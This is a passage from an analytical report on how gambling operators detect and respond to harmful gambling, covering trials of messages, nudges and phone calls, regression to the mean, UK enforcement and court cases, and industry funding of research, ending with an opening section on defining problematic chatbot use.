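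There are few estimates of how often people who reach a limit go on to gamble with other operators. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, conducted after the company introduced an overall loss limit. Very few gambled with other operators once they reached the limit. This is some reassurance, but people who had left Norsk Tipping because of the limit were unlikely to answer. *Self-exclusion from gambling* cites an estimate that unlicensed gambling makes up about a third of all gambling in Norway. Players therefore have other places to gamble, but the estimate doesn't show how much unlicensed gambling the limits caused.

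The Swedish figures give a better idea of the scale among people who have self-excluded. If 38% gamble despite the register, about six in ten don't, or at least say they don't. A ban that works for that many people is worth having, even though it fails for the rest.

People who get round Sweden's self-exclusion register may be the ones who most need help. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* found that patients who gambled despite the register were more likely to have other psychiatric conditions, and that they most often did so on unregistered sites, where Swedish limits and exclusions don't apply. A strict limit could therefore help most customers but leave a minority worse off.

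Linking licensed operators, as Germany does, stops people from moving between those companies but not from leaving the licensed market. Finland may soon test the opposite change. Its monopoly is due to end in 2027, and Marionneau and colleagues expect the reform to replace limits covering the whole legal online market with separate limits at each operator. If people then lose more in total while staying within every limit, that would be good evidence that the market-wide limits had been reducing their losses.

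## Do messages, feedback and phone calls reduce gambling?

Customers can keep gambling after a message or phone call, so these work only if they change what people know or want. Automated messages seem to have little effect. The best results come from short phone calls from trained staff to people who were losing thousands of euros a year.

### Pop-ups during play

The simplest message is a pop-up that interrupts play and shows everyone the same text. The Austrian site win2day showed one to people who had played 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour, and fewer than 1% stopped. The site then tried a version that also compared players' gambling with other people's. *The use of personalized messages on wagering behavior of Swedish online gamblers* (Auer and Griffiths, 2020) summarises the result, which comes from two random samples of 800,000 sessions. Players stopped in 1.39%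 of sessions with the new pop-up and 0.67% with the old one, a difference of about seven sessions in every 1,000.

Many players may not take in the message. In experiments with a virtual slot machine at a Canadian gambling venue, about half the players couldn't recall the content of a pop-up about their losses, even when it stayed on the screen for ten seconds. The pop-up also didn't help players keep to a limit.

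### Why flagged customers gamble less the next week

Operators usually contact people after an unusually heavy spell of gambling, which makes it hard to tell whether the contact worked. Marta normally deposits £20 a week. Suppose the site emails her after her bad week in May, and the next week she deposits £20. The email may have helped, but she might have gone back to £20 anyway. If we select people because of an extreme result, their next result will on average be closer to their usual one, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

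Suppose a site has 1,000 customers. Of these, 100 lose £500 every week. The other 900 lose £50 in most weeks but £500 in one week out of ten. In a typical week, 190 people lose £500: the 100 heavy gamblers and 90 of the others. The site sends all 190 a message, and nobody reads it. The next week, the 100 heavy gamblers lose £500 again, and so do nine of the other 90, while the remaining 81 lose £50. The average loss among the 190 falls 38%, from £500 to £308, although nobody has changed their habits.

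Comparing these people's losses before and after the message would make it seem to have caused the whole 38% fall. A randomised trial would send the message to a random half of the 190 and nothing to the other half. If the message did nothing, losses in both halves would fall by about 38%. If the message cut losses by a tenth, they would fall by about 45% in the half that received it, and the message would have caused only about a seventh of that fall.

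Researchers who can't randomise often compare people who got a message with similar people who didn't. This helps only if the two groups have similar long-term habits. If a study pairs one of the 90 occasional big losers with one of the 100 heavy gamblers because both lost £500 last week, the two will probably lose different amounts next week even if neither gets a message.

Delfabbro and colleagues found that studies of protective tools generally compare gamblers' behaviour before and after the intervention, and only some include a comparison group. Auer and Griffiths worked on most of these studies.

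### Personal messages and withdrawal nudges

Personal messages tell players about their own gambling. Auer and Griffiths studied 7,134 customers of five Swedish sites owned by the ComeOn Group. When software detected signs such as high losses, rising deposits or more than four hours of play a day, it showed the player a message at the next login. One message told players that they seemed to be depositing more lately and suggested a deposit limit. Players bet significantly less on the day they read a message, and over the following seven days, than in the week before.

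This design is the most exposed to regression to the mean. The study had no comparison group, and the software chose most of the players because their gambling had recently been high or rising. The study also counted a message as successful on the day itself if the player bet less than their daily average for the previous week, a test players can meet without changing their behaviour. Someone who bets £10 on six days and £150 on the seventh averages £30 a day and bets less than that on six days out of seven. However, the study left out anyone who stopped betting altogether after a message, so it may have missed some successes.

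An experiment at Norway's state operator, Norsk Tipping, provides better evidence that personal feedback can work. In *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers*, Auer and Griffiths (2016) randomly selected 17,452 players and tested different combinations of personal figures, comparisons with other players and recommendations. They later reported that 5,528 players took part. Personal feedback about recent losses reduced gambling, and comparisons with other players had no significant additional effect. But if most of the selected players never saw the feedback, those who did may have been unusually interested in controlling their gambling.

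A nudge steers a choice without forbidding anything or making any option much more expensive. *Nudging Online Gamblers to Withdraw Money* tested two nudges at the Dutch national lottery operator, which also runs casino games and sports betting. One went to players who had won more than €250 the day before. It suggested that they spend some of the money on a nice dinner or treat, because otherwise it might soon be gone. Of the players who read it, 38% withdrew money that day, compared with 14% of similar players who hadn't read a message. Their median withdrawal was €400, compared with €165. The other nudge went to frequent players who had deposited at least €500 in a month, rarely withdrew anything and had lost money the day before. Of those who read it, 18% withdrew money, compared with 10% of similar players.

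These gaps are large, but the nudges may not have caused all of them. To read a message, players had to open the part of the site that lists their bets, deposits and withdrawals. People who have just won and are thinking of cashing out seem more likely to look there. The study matched players on their results over seven days, so some of the comparison group may have won earlier in the week and already withdrawn the money. It also measured only same-day withdrawals, so it's unclear whether people soon paid the money back in. Among the quarter of players who had deposited the most, the nudge after a win had no statistically significant effect (27% withdrew, compared with 17%).

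### Teaching players how the games work

Some gamblers wrongly believe that a win becomes more likely after a run of losses. If such beliefs lead people to gamble too much, correcting them might help. *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* (Arshad, Lakew and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a trial at Norsk Tipping. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

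Between May 2022 and January 2023, the company randomly assigned 18,981 new online casino customers to a video, a quiz or no lesson on their third day of play. The video lasted 49 seconds. The quiz covered the same material in three questions:

- how many spins there are between prizes of 10,000 kroner (about €850) or more;
- whether losing several times in a row makes a win more likely (it doesn't);
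- how many casino "wins" are really losses, because the prize is smaller than the stake.

The company also varied when the lesson appeared and whether customers could skip it. Compulsory lessons blocked the next game until the customer dealt with them.

| Version | Customers | Completed the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Optional video before play | 2,720 | 7.1% |
| Optional quiz before play | 2,715 | 23.6% |
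| Compulsory video before play | 2,697 | 98.1% |
| Compulsory quiz before play | 2,712 | 99.2% |
| Compulsory video after the first game | 2,628 | 69.5% |
| Compulsory quiz after the first game | 2,679 | 83.0% |
| No lesson | 2,830 | – |

The researchers had weekly account data for 12 weeks before the lesson and 12 weeks after it, though new casino customers had no earlier casino play to compare. Their main analysis covered the first week after the lesson, in case any effect was short-lived. They compared medians and 75th percentiles (the level that a quarter of customers exceed) because a few heavy gamblers can distort an average. The main measure of losses was theoretical loss, the amount staked multiplied by the share the operator keeps in the long run. If a slot pays back 96% of stakes, a player who stakes £1,000 has a theoretical loss of £40, whatever they actually win or lose.

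The lessons changed almost nothing. In the first week, the 75th percentile for casino stakes was 2,570 kroner (€218) in the group without a lesson and 62 kroner lower in the group with one (margin of error from 350 kroner lower to 226 higher). The same percentile for theoretical casino losses was about 22 kroner in both groups. Deposits over the full 12 weeks did not differ significantly, and customers who had a lesson were no more likely to take a self-test, take a break, self-exclude or change their loss limit.

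Low completion doesn't explain this result. About 37% of the customers who were offered a lesson never finished it, which would have diluted any benefit, but nearly everyone finished the lessons that were compulsory before play, and those groups didn't differ from the control group either. In the first week, the median theoretical loss was about 10 kroner (less than €1) lower with the compulsory quiz before play than with the optional quiz, but slightly higher with the compulsory video than with the optional one.

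Arshad and colleagues didn't test whether the lessons corrected anyone's beliefs. Customers may have learned nothing in 49 seconds, or they may have learned the facts and gambled as before. The second explanation is plausible, because information centres in casinos have corrected misconceptions about randomness without changing how people gamble. Norsk Tipping's compulsory loss limits may also have left less room for improvement. The company gave the lessons to all kinds of new customers, so the trial can't rule out a benefit for people who already had gambling problems.

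Customers' ratings of the lessons aren't very informative. Only about a quarter to two-fifths of those who finished the lessons rated them, and within each group the average scores for relevance, usefulness and disruption were almost identical, probably because many people clicked the same number for all three.

### Phone calls and letters

Norsk Tipping also ran the strongest trial of contact from staff. In *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling*, Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2020) selected customers from the 0.5% who had lost the most in a year, on average 88,197 kroner (about €7,500). They sorted these customers into 1,003 groups of three people of the same sex and similar age and losses. In each group, they randomly assigned one person to get a phone call, one to get a letter and one to get neither.

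The callers were trained in motivational interviewing, a style of conversation that helps people put their own reasons for change into words. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes how the calls went. The caller explained that the company was contacting the customers who had lost the most, and asked whether the customer had time to talk. The customer guessed how much they had won or lost over the past year and could then hear the real figure. The caller encouraged them to reflect on it, mentioned limits and breaks, and helped set these up if the customer wanted. Calls lasted six minutes on average. The letter contained similar information and questions.

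| Contact | Fall in theoretical loss over 12 weeks | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 29% | 30% |
| Letter | 15% | 13% |
| None | 3% | 7% |

The 12-week figures come from a summary in Auer and Griffiths (2022), *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*. The 7% fall among people who were not contacted probably includes some regression to the mean. The fall is small partly because the company selected people by their losses over a whole year, which vary less than losses in a single week. Beyond that 7%, the calls reduced theoretical losses by 23 percentage points and the letters by six.

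A calling programme would probably achieve less overall than these percentages suggest. Staff reached only 633 of the 1,003 people they were supposed to call, and the 12-month figures cover only the 596 groups in which both the call and the letter got through. If the programme did nothing for people who never answered, the average benefit across the whole list would be about 15 points instead of 23. Calls still did significantly better than no contact when Jonsson and colleagues compared everyone as originally assigned. More than 93% of the customers stayed with the company for the year, though some may have moved part of their gambling elsewhere.

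The calls seem to suit heavy casino players better than heavy lottery players. By the end of the call, staff judged 58% of the casino players ready to change, compared with 26% of the lottery players. Calls also reduced losses more than letters did for the casino players, but Jonsson and colleagues found no significant difference for the lottery players. A letter may be enough for heavy lottery players.

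Sweden's state operator, Svenska Spel, makes similar calls to customers with heavy losses or a worrying self-test result. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,420 people whom staff reached with 1,504 who didn't answer three attempts. Among those reached, average theoretical losses fell by 25% in the four weeks after the call, from 2,770 kronor a week to 2,064. Losses also fell by 19% among those who didn't answer, from 2,322 kronor to 1,879, so the 25% fall alone would make the calls look more effective than the comparison suggests.

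The remaining gap of about six points is a better, though still rough, estimate of the calls' effect. The people reached were slightly older, included fewer women and had lost more beforehand. The comparison also excluded 241 people who answered but didn't want to talk, which probably makes the calls look more effective than they were. The evidence is stronger that the calls changed what customers did to protect themselves. Of those reached, 10% set or lowered a limit, compared with 5% of the others, and 11% self-excluded, compared with 8%. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, past losses and type of gambling.

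A Dutch study found that emails worked about as well as calls, but its design was weaker than the Norwegian trial's. Auer and Griffiths compared 1,592 customers whom the operator had contacted with similar customers whom it hadn't. Over the next 30 days, 62% of those emailed and 66% of those called reduced their deposits by more, or increased them by less, than their matches did. The researchers expected 50% if contact had no effect. The difference between emails and calls was not significant, but the operator chose whom to call, and it called people who were depositing much more. The researchers also couldn't find matches for many of the heaviest spenders.

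The 50% benchmark is doubtful too. The study compared each person with the mean of their matches, of whom there were eight on average. If one match suddenly deposits ten times as much as before, the mean rises and most people fall below it, whether or not anyone has contacted them. This matters less for the number of days gambled, which can't exceed 30 in a 30-day period. On that measure, 49% of people who were emailed and 55% of those who were called did better than their matches, neither significantly different from 50%.

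Of these studies, only the Norwegian trial of calls and letters shows an effect that lasted a year. The studies of personal messages and nudges followed people for a day or a week. But calls take far more work than messages or nudges. *Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator* reports that two or three full-time employees made the Swedish calls, and the data cover 3,562 people over eight months. An operator with hundreds of thousands of customers could call only a small share of them.

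### Effects on harm

None of these operator studies measured harm. Trials outside the industry have measured it more often, usually with a questionnaire.

*Personalized Feedback Interventions for Indicated Prevention of Gambling Disorder* (Smith, Free and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 randomised trials of personal feedback with 9,869 participants. Two-thirds of the trials took place in the United States, and many recruited students. Effects are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's results are spread, and negative numbers mean less gambling or harm. At the first follow-up, an average of seven weeks after the feedback, the effect was −0.06, which could be due to chance. At the last follow-up, after an average of about 30 weeks, it was −0.10 overall, −0.12 for spending and −0.16 for harm, with almost no effect on how often people gambled.

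An effect of −0.16 is small. The average person who got feedback reported less harm than about 56% of the people who didn't, compared with 50% if feedback had no effect. The margin of error runs from −0.32 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. Smith and colleagues suggest the benefit may grow with time, but only ten of the trials contributed to the later result, and those trials may have tested better programmes.

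Human contact again seems to matter. At the first check, the effect was −0.18 in trials where a therapist delivered the feedback and −0.03 in the others. Programmes that used motivational interviewing had an effect of −0.19, compared with −0.02 for those that didn't. These comparisons would be weak evidence alone, because the trials had different participants, but they are consistent with the Norwegian trial, which randomly assigned similar people to a call or a letter with much the same content.

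Showing people how their gambling compares with that of others may reduce harm a little even if they gamble just as often. *The efficacy of Personalized Normative Feedback interventions across addictions* found that this feedback had no significant effect on how often people gambled but slightly reduced the severity of their symptoms. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a trial in which students who received feedback reported spending less and having fewer gambling problems than students who only answered questions. These reports may be too favourable, because students who learn they gamble more than their classmates have a reason to play down their problems when researchers ask again.

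## How revenue and industry funding shape detection

The phone calls that worked best in Norway also cost the operator, Norsk Tipping, money. Among customers who had been losing an average of 88,197 kroner a year, the calls cut theoretical losses by about 23 percentage points more than no contact did. If real losses fell by the same proportion, each six-minute conversation cost the company roughly 20,000 kroner (€1,700) in revenue. A commercial operator faces the same loss of revenue, must answer to shareholders, and chooses, within loose rules, which customers count as at risk.

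### How much of the revenue is at stake

In their review of detection models, Marionneau and colleagues write that gambling businesses depend on high spenders, who usually have gambling problems, so effective prevention lowers revenue. They don't quantify this. A good estimate needs both a company's revenue from each customer and an independent measure of who has a problem, and few studies have combined the two.

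Records from bwin, now about 20 years old, give an idea of how concentrated deposits are. In a typical group of 100 customers who never hit a deposit limit, the biggest depositor paid in more than €3,768 in their peak month, while the bottom 50 together paid in at most €2,500 in theirs. These figures cover deposits, not losses, but any company with customers like these will care a great deal about its top few percent.

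How much comes from problem gamblers depends on how common they are and how much more they lose than other customers. If p is the base rate and k is a problem gambler's average loss divided by everyone else's, then:

share of revenue = (p × k) / (p × k + 1 − p)

The table uses the rate of problem gambling in PwC's survey (6.3%) and Tran and colleagues' estimate for players of online casino games or slots (15.8%).

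| Average loss of a problem gambler compared with other customers | Share of revenue at a base rate of 6.3% | Share of revenue at a base rate of 15.8% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6% | 16% |
| 2.4 times as much | 14% | 31% |
| 5 times as much | 25% | 48% |

The ratio in the middle row comes from Auer and Griffiths' North American study, where problem gamblers made 34 deposits a month and other players made 14. Using it means assuming that losses rise in line with deposits, which nobody has checked. In their European casino study, by contrast, problem gamblers were 26% of the sample but staked only about 14% of the money in the previous month, probably because so many of them had just taken a break.

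It seems plausible that people who score 8 or more on the PGSI provide a quarter or a third of an online casino's revenue, though the evidence would also fit a much smaller share. This estimate leaves out harmful spending by people who score between 1 and 7, who made up more than half of PwC's respondents.

### One customer model, two uses

A marketing department can work out who spends the most, who is about to leave and who responds to a bonus from much the same account data that a risk team uses. Marionneau and colleagues found that one commercial product, Bet Buddy, served both purposes on a single platform. The same customer-sorting algorithm could direct protective messages, personalised content and promotions, and could also detect and prevent customer departures ("churn").

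The two uses can call for opposite actions. Suppose Marta stays away for ten days after her bad week in May. A churn model would flag her as a regular customer who has gone quiet, and the operator would usually respond by offering free spins. A risk model would flag her as someone who may be trying to stop and should not get an offer. British rules require the operator to stop marketing to her only if it has already found strong signs of harm. Marta's score of 74 would therefore block the free spins if the threshold were 70, but not if it were 80. A high threshold saves the operator the cost of phone calls and also keeps more customers on the mailing list.

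Zahra Shakeri, a public health researcher at the University of Toronto, has worked on models that detect risky behaviour. She warned in the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling* that companies could repurpose such models to find the users most responsive to promotions.

Using an outside supplier may reduce the temptation to tamper with the score. The American betting company Fanatics uses Neccton, the risk-scoring system that Michael Auer developed, and Fanatics' head of responsible gaming told the newspaper that the company doesn't touch the algorithm. But the supplier's customers are still gambling companies. Xuvi, another vendor in Marionneau and colleagues' review, advertised that clients could adjust the indicators, or even the outcome the model predicts, to fit what they wish to consider problematic. The operator's own staff also decide how to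 respond to the score, whoever computes it.

According to Direct Message News' *Judge rules sky bets marketing unlawful* (2026), Britain's High Court found that Sky Betting & Gaming had unlawfully targeted a problem gambler with 1,389 marketing emails. The outlet suggested that, if the reasoning survives appeal, operators could face claims from other customers whose harm was visible in the data used to target them. This would make dual use of the data legally risky, because a company that used it to target a customer could hardly claim that it was unable to notice his trouble.

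### VIP schemes

The conflict is sharpest in VIP schemes, which reward heavy spenders with bonuses, hospitality and often a personal account manager. Operators choose VIPs by deposits, stakes and frequency of play, which are also among the main markers of harm. In McAuliffe and colleagues' test of the industry's own markers, the highest scorers were mostly the biggest bettors. An operator's VIP list and its list of high-risk customers would probably share many names.

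An account manager could be very good at detecting problem gambling, because they talk to the customer and may hear about debts or a divorce that don't appear in account records. But the manager's job is to keep the customer betting, and the customer has reasons to hide any problems.

Lee Gibson's case against Betfair, which SBC News (2024) reported as a dispute over a VIP's losses, illustrates this. Gibson lost about £1.48 million over ten years on Betfair's exchange, according to the law firm CMS. Customers of a betting exchange bet against each other, so most of this went to other gamblers, while Betfair earned commission. Gibson told Betfair several times that he was wealthy and could afford to lose. The court accepted that Betfair didn't know he was a problem gambler and had no reason to know. SBC News also reports that customer care teams would have taken responsibility for him if he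 had asked for restrictions, but he never did.

An operator that relies on a customer's word will miss people who hide their gambling. This is foreseeable, because lying about gambling is a recognised symptom of gambling disorder. Bank records would be better evidence, but a VIP customer who is asked for them might move to a competitor.

### Clear signals, late action

The Gambling Commission's enforcement cases show most clearly what some operators did with the data they had. Its *£10m fine for online operator Platinum Gaming Limited* (2025) concerns the company that runs Unibet's British site. Its *Paddy Power Betfair to pay £2m for regulatory failures* (2025) describes a settlement with four companies that trade as Paddy Power and Betfair. Each row below describes one customer.

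| Operator | What the customer did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum Gaming | Lost £5,000 within 24 hours of registering and over £16,000 in less than three months | Didn't identify the player as at risk |
| Platinum Gaming | Lost over £31,000 in nine months and hit a monthly loss limit six times | Made no contact |
| Platinum Gaming | Exceeded a £2,500 loss limit within 16 minutes of registering | Didn't identify the player as possibly at risk |
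| Paddy Power Betfair | Deposited £12,000 in 15 days | Picked out the account for review only after this |
| Paddy Power Betfair | Lost £12,300 in five weeks | Picked out the customer for contact only after this |
| Paddy Power Betfair | Staked £86,000 in 16 days and lost £6,000 | Didn't review the account manually |
| Paddy Power Betfair | Played in intense bursts, including one session of 7 hours 46 minutes with over 300 bets worth £20,000 | Reviewed the account only after it hit a loss trigger |

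The last customer shows how the choice of marker affects revenue. Session length and betting speed were available that same night, whereas a loss trigger reacts only after the customer has lost the money. Even when the operator eventually acts, the delay brings it revenue. Suppose the customer who lost £12,300 in five weeks had lost it evenly, and that a phone call would have stopped him. A call after one week would have saved him about £9,800 and reduced the operator's revenue by the same amount.

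Some failures look more like software errors than deliberate misconduct. In another case, the Gambling Commission found that an operator's system set monthly deposit limits automatically but applied them to calendar months and left out the customer's first deposit. One customer with a £3,000 monthly limit lost £5,000 in less than 24 hours. Another lost £7,500 in 18 days despite a limit of £2,000. An operator could easily miss an error that blocked too few deposits, whereas one that blocked too many would have shown up in its accounts at once.

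Operators can also respond too mildly. CMS's *Gambling operators hit by flurry of Gambling Commission regulatory action* describes a Spreadex customer who hit a daily deposit limit several times in a short period. The Commission found that the company should have intervened more strongly to check whether he was being harmed. The licence rule requires immediate strong action where appropriate.

Corbett Bookmakers, which runs 36 betting premises rather than an online service, was fined for missing a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days, according to the Gambling Commission's *£686,070 fine for Corbett Bookmakers Limited* (2025). It also failed to interact adequately with someone who placed 56 bets and lost £3,523 in a four-hour session. Better algorithms would not have solved that problem, because the customer was in the shop, where staff could see them.

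Customers' accounts are consistent with these cases. Marionneau and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which people with gambling problems said that operators had not intervened, although their gambling was clearly excessive. The suggested causes were weak enforcement, poor guidance from regulators and the operators' interest in profit. People who agree to such interviews probably had worse experiences than most, so we can't use the study to estimate how often this happens.

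The regulator publishes enforcement cases because something went wrong, but the cases don't establish why. The Christian Institute's *Betting giant to pay £2m over serious welfare failings* reports that Flutter, which owns Paddy Power and Betfair, said nothing suggested any of the customers had come to harm. That may be true of some of them, since a person can stake £86,000 and lose £6,000 without being in trouble. But the rule requires operators to react to indicators of harm, and an operator that hasn't reviewed the account has little basis for saying the customer was fine.

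Whether a fine makes it unprofitable to ignore customers with heavy losses depends on how many of them a company has. Platinum Gaming's £10 million penalty, which also covered failures in its money-laundering controls, equals the losses of 625 customers who each lose £16,000. If the company had only a few such customers, ignoring them lost it money, but if it had thousands, the fine may have cost less than proper intervention would have. Both companies had already paid penalties in 2023, Platinum £2.9 million and Paddy Power Betfair £490,000, which were evidently too small to prevent a second case.

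### Luke Ashton's risk rating

Luke Ashton, a 40-year-old print finisher from Leicester who had gambled with Betfair, died by suicide in April 2021. The inquest into his death produced an unusually detailed public account of how Betfair's detection system assessed him.

The coroner's report *Luke Ashton* (Cartwright, 2023) records that Betfair had rated Ashton a low-risk gambler. His deposits, losses and time online had all risen, and his gambling was at its most intense in the last ten weeks of his life. He had at various times excluded himself from products and set limits on deposits or losses. Betfair's algorithm still didn't flag him, partly because his gambling did not look exceptional compared with the average customer's.

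This is the weakness of markers that compare people only with other customers. Ashton's own earlier record would have been a more telling comparison. A purely relative standard is also convenient for an operator, because if only exceptional customers can be high-risk, the number of people it has to contact stays small however many are being harmed.

Leigh Day's *Coroner concludes Luke Ashton died as a result of gambling disorder* (2023), an account by the law firm that represented Ashton's widow, Annie, summarises the evidence of Richard Clarke, a Flutter executive. Clarke explained that customers rated low risk, as Ashton was, received only automated emails and no contact from the safer gambling team. He accepted that the company should have done more in March 2021. David Forrest, an expert on gambling records, told the inquest that there were significant signs of harm in 2019 and 2020 and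 that they increased dramatically in early 2021. He thought Betfair should have considered restrictions, possibly including closing the account. In the same period, the marketing system gave Ashton a larger free bet and entry to a promotion because he was betting more, a change that the risk system discounted.

Cartwright concluded that Ashton had a gambling disorder, that it contributed to his decision to take his own life, and that Betfair had missed opportunities that might have changed the outcome. He was concerned that the company seemed to measure its responsibilities only against regulatory standards, not good practice. The Gambling Commission decided not to take regulatory action. Leigh Day's *Gambling reform campaigner Annie Ashton files legal challenge to Gambling Commission’s decision* (2025) reports that Annie Ashton asked the High Court for permission to challenge that decision.

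### What operators owe their customers in English law

If customers could sue for missed signals, operators would have a financial reason to look for them. English courts have mostly ruled out such claims. In December 2025 the Court of Appeal rejected Gibson's claim and confirmed that operators owe customers no general duty of care. However, the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) advised that operators must still intervene when they have actual or "constructive" knowledge of problem gambling, meaning they knew or should have known about it.

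At trial in June 2026, the Ashton family's lawyers argued that Betfair had created or prolonged the danger through an addictive product, inducements and free bets (Claims Journal, 2026). They also wanted the court to use the regulator's rules, either as grounds for a duty of care or as the standard for judging whether Betfair had met one.

The judge, Mr Justice Swift, dismissed the claim in November. Andrews (2026) sets out his reasoning in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care*, published on the website of the chambers where two of the defendant's barristers work. A duty arises only if psychiatric injury is foreseeable. That is likely only if the operator knows that a customer has been diagnosed with gambling disorder, or the customer's behaviour is so extreme that it shows a total lack of control. Swift held that the regulator's rules cover a much wider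 range of harm and are too imprecise to apply in a civil claim. He also stressed personal autonomy and the difficulty of identifying customers at risk.

Bethan Lloyd, a partner at the law firm Wiggin, says in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) that the ruling matters mainly because it narrows when an operator can be held to have known about a customer's disorder. A risk score falls far short of the standard for such knowledge. A model might estimate an 80% chance that someone would score 8 or more on the PGSI, but that is neither a diagnosis nor proof of a total loss of control.

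If companies have a duty to act only when they know about a problem, they may be tempted not to look for one. The "should have known" test is meant to prevent this, but the threshold for liability is so high that companies will rarely be held liable under it. On the other hand, the ruling gives operators little reason to fear that better detection will expose them to lawsuits. For most customers, then, the regulator is the only outside source of pressure on operators.

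Swift also found that the evidence didn't establish that Ashton had a gambling disorder, although the coroner had concluded that he did. The court and the coroner disagreed even though experts had examined his betting records in detail, so it is unsurprising that researchers struggle to find a reliable label for thousands of living customers.

### Who pays for the research

Much of the evidence on detection comes from researchers with ties to the gambling industry. Of the 31 academic studies in Marionneau and colleagues' review, 17 (55%) had such ties. Five of these declared direct industry funding, and 12 declared no funding but reported industry connections or affiliations. The other 14 studies had academic or government funding. The review's summary table gives a different count, listing ten studies with industry or private funding, and misprints their share as 37% instead of 32%.

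A few people account for many of these ties. Auer, the developer of Neccton, co-wrote eight of the 31 studies, of which two had industry funding and six had no declared funding. Catania worked for Kindred when she studied customers of its Unibet site. Tracy Schrans, whose company built early systems for casinos, co-wrote Ghaharian and colleagues' proposal for an independent benchmark. Marionneau and colleagues found that Kindred, an operator with its own detection model, and Openbet, an outside supplier, cited papers by Auer, Griffiths and Catania as the scientific basis for their models.

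This doesn't make the papers wrong. Auer and Griffiths have published results that are awkward for anyone selling detection software, including that most of their own measures of chasing losses failed. Marionneau and colleagues also have a stake, since they are investigating a regulator-led model and recommend that regulators take over from the industry.

The review lists each study's funder but doesn't compare results by funder. The accuracy of models that predict PGSI scores allows a crude check on whether funding has changed the findings. Two academically funded projects reported AUCs of 0.84 in Quebec and between 0.63 and 0.82 in France. An industry-funded study of poker players reported 0.73, and Auer and Griffiths reported 0.73 and 0.79. These figures show no sign that industry ties inflate accuracy, but they come from a handful of models tested on different customers, so a fairly large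 bias could go undetected.

Bias seems more likely in the choice of question and method. An operator can welcome a study of whether a message reduces betting the next day and decline one on how much revenue comes from people with a PGSI score of 8 or more. It may also prefer a before-and-after comparison to a randomised trial, because regression to the mean makes almost any message look effective in a before-and-after comparison. The literature as a whole could then be too favourable even if every researcher reported their results honestly.

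Researchers who work with operators reasonably reply that only operators hold the data. Without operators' cooperation there would be no account-based research, and some of that research has been unflattering to the operators. In published randomised trials, prompting customers at Paf to set limits had no detectable effect on losses, and the lessons at Norsk Tipping changed almost nothing.

Norsk Tipping's status as a state-controlled monopoly may help. It has no licensed rival in its own games to take the customers it discourages, and the public expects it to limit harm. That makes its trials more credible, although a state that receives gambling revenue has a financial interest too. The same conditions make the trials a poor guide to what a company would do in a competitive market.

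Disclosing industry funding lets readers treat a study's findings more cautiously, though they can't know how cautious to be. Registering hypotheses in advance is more effective, but neither measure helps when an operator doesn't allow a study in the first place. Outsiders can also rarely check completed studies. Only four of the 31 studies shared their data, and only five shared their code. Confidentiality agreements with gambling companies were the reason in most cases where researchers didn't share.

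### Independent money, data and models

Britain changed how it funds gambling research in April 2025, when a statutory levy replaced operators' voluntary donations. Online operators pay 1.1% of their gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings), and a fifth of the levy's proceeds goes to research. A company can no longer withhold its contribution because it dislikes the results. But levy-funded researchers still need an operator's permission to use its customer records, and this is a harder problem to solve than funding.

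Compulsory access to data would deal with the other half. A regulator could require operators, as a licence condition, to supply records without names to an independent research body. This would allow the benchmark that Ghaharian and colleagues want, and it would also help the better companies. As they point out, an operator can now claim that its protection is adequate without revealing how its system works, and a company with a good system cannot prove it. Privacy is a serious obstacle, because a detailed betting history may identify a person even without a name.

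Marionneau and colleagues think the best option could be a single detection system for all operators, maintained by an independent authority. If that proves impossible, they want regulators at least to define what companies must measure, which thresholds apply and how this will be checked. Otherwise, they argue, operators only have to measure something, and regulators can't tell whether it works. In 2025 they were developing their own proposal in Finland with funding from the health ministry. Spain's regulator already has a mandate to create one model for all its licensees.

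A central model could add up Marta's losses on four sites, which no single operator can do, and whoever set its threshold would not lose money by setting it low. But a blind spot in the model would affect every customer in the country at once, a risk that today's separate systems avoid. The conflict of interest would also remain after a customer was flagged. Unless the authority contacted people itself, the operator's staff would still have to call a customer who brings in thousands of pounds a year and help them spend less. However, the authority would hold the list of flagged customers, so it could count how many the operator had called and how long each had waited.

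## What counts as problematic chatbot use

Gambling operators can test their risk scores against the PGSI, but chatbot researchers have no equivalent because they haven't agreed on what the problem is. A working definition of problematic chatbot use is use of a conversational AI that a person struggles to control or that damages their health, relationships, work or judgement. This covers several quite different problems. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found three main definitions: addiction, emotional dependence, and relying on AI instead of thinking for oneself. Eight of the studies gave no definition.

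### Addiction, dependence and damaged judgement

The largest group, 16 studies, treats the problem as a behavioural addiction or as compulsive use. The usual model comes from Mark Griffiths, the psychologist who co-wrote many of the gambling studies with Auer and Catania. It has six components:

- salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour;
- mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel;
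- tolerance: they need more of it to get the same effect;
- withdrawal: they feel bad when they can't do it;
- conflict: it interferes with other parts of their life;
- relapse: they try to cut down and fail.

A detector built on this definition would look for loss of control. A company can see some signs of this in its own records, such as a user deleting an account and opening a new one a week later. The company would learn about a skipped class or an argument with a parent only if the user mentioned it.

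*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* describes emotional dependence as how strongly someone relies on the conversation to manage distress, and whether they keep control over their use. Design can encourage this dependence. Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion*, argue that warmth and an apparent personality lead people to treat a chatbot as a social being. A detector would have to analyse the content of messages. Affection alone would be a poor signal because companion apps are built to invite it, so the detector would need to look for signs that the user can't cope with a bad day without the chatbot, or has stopped turning to other people.

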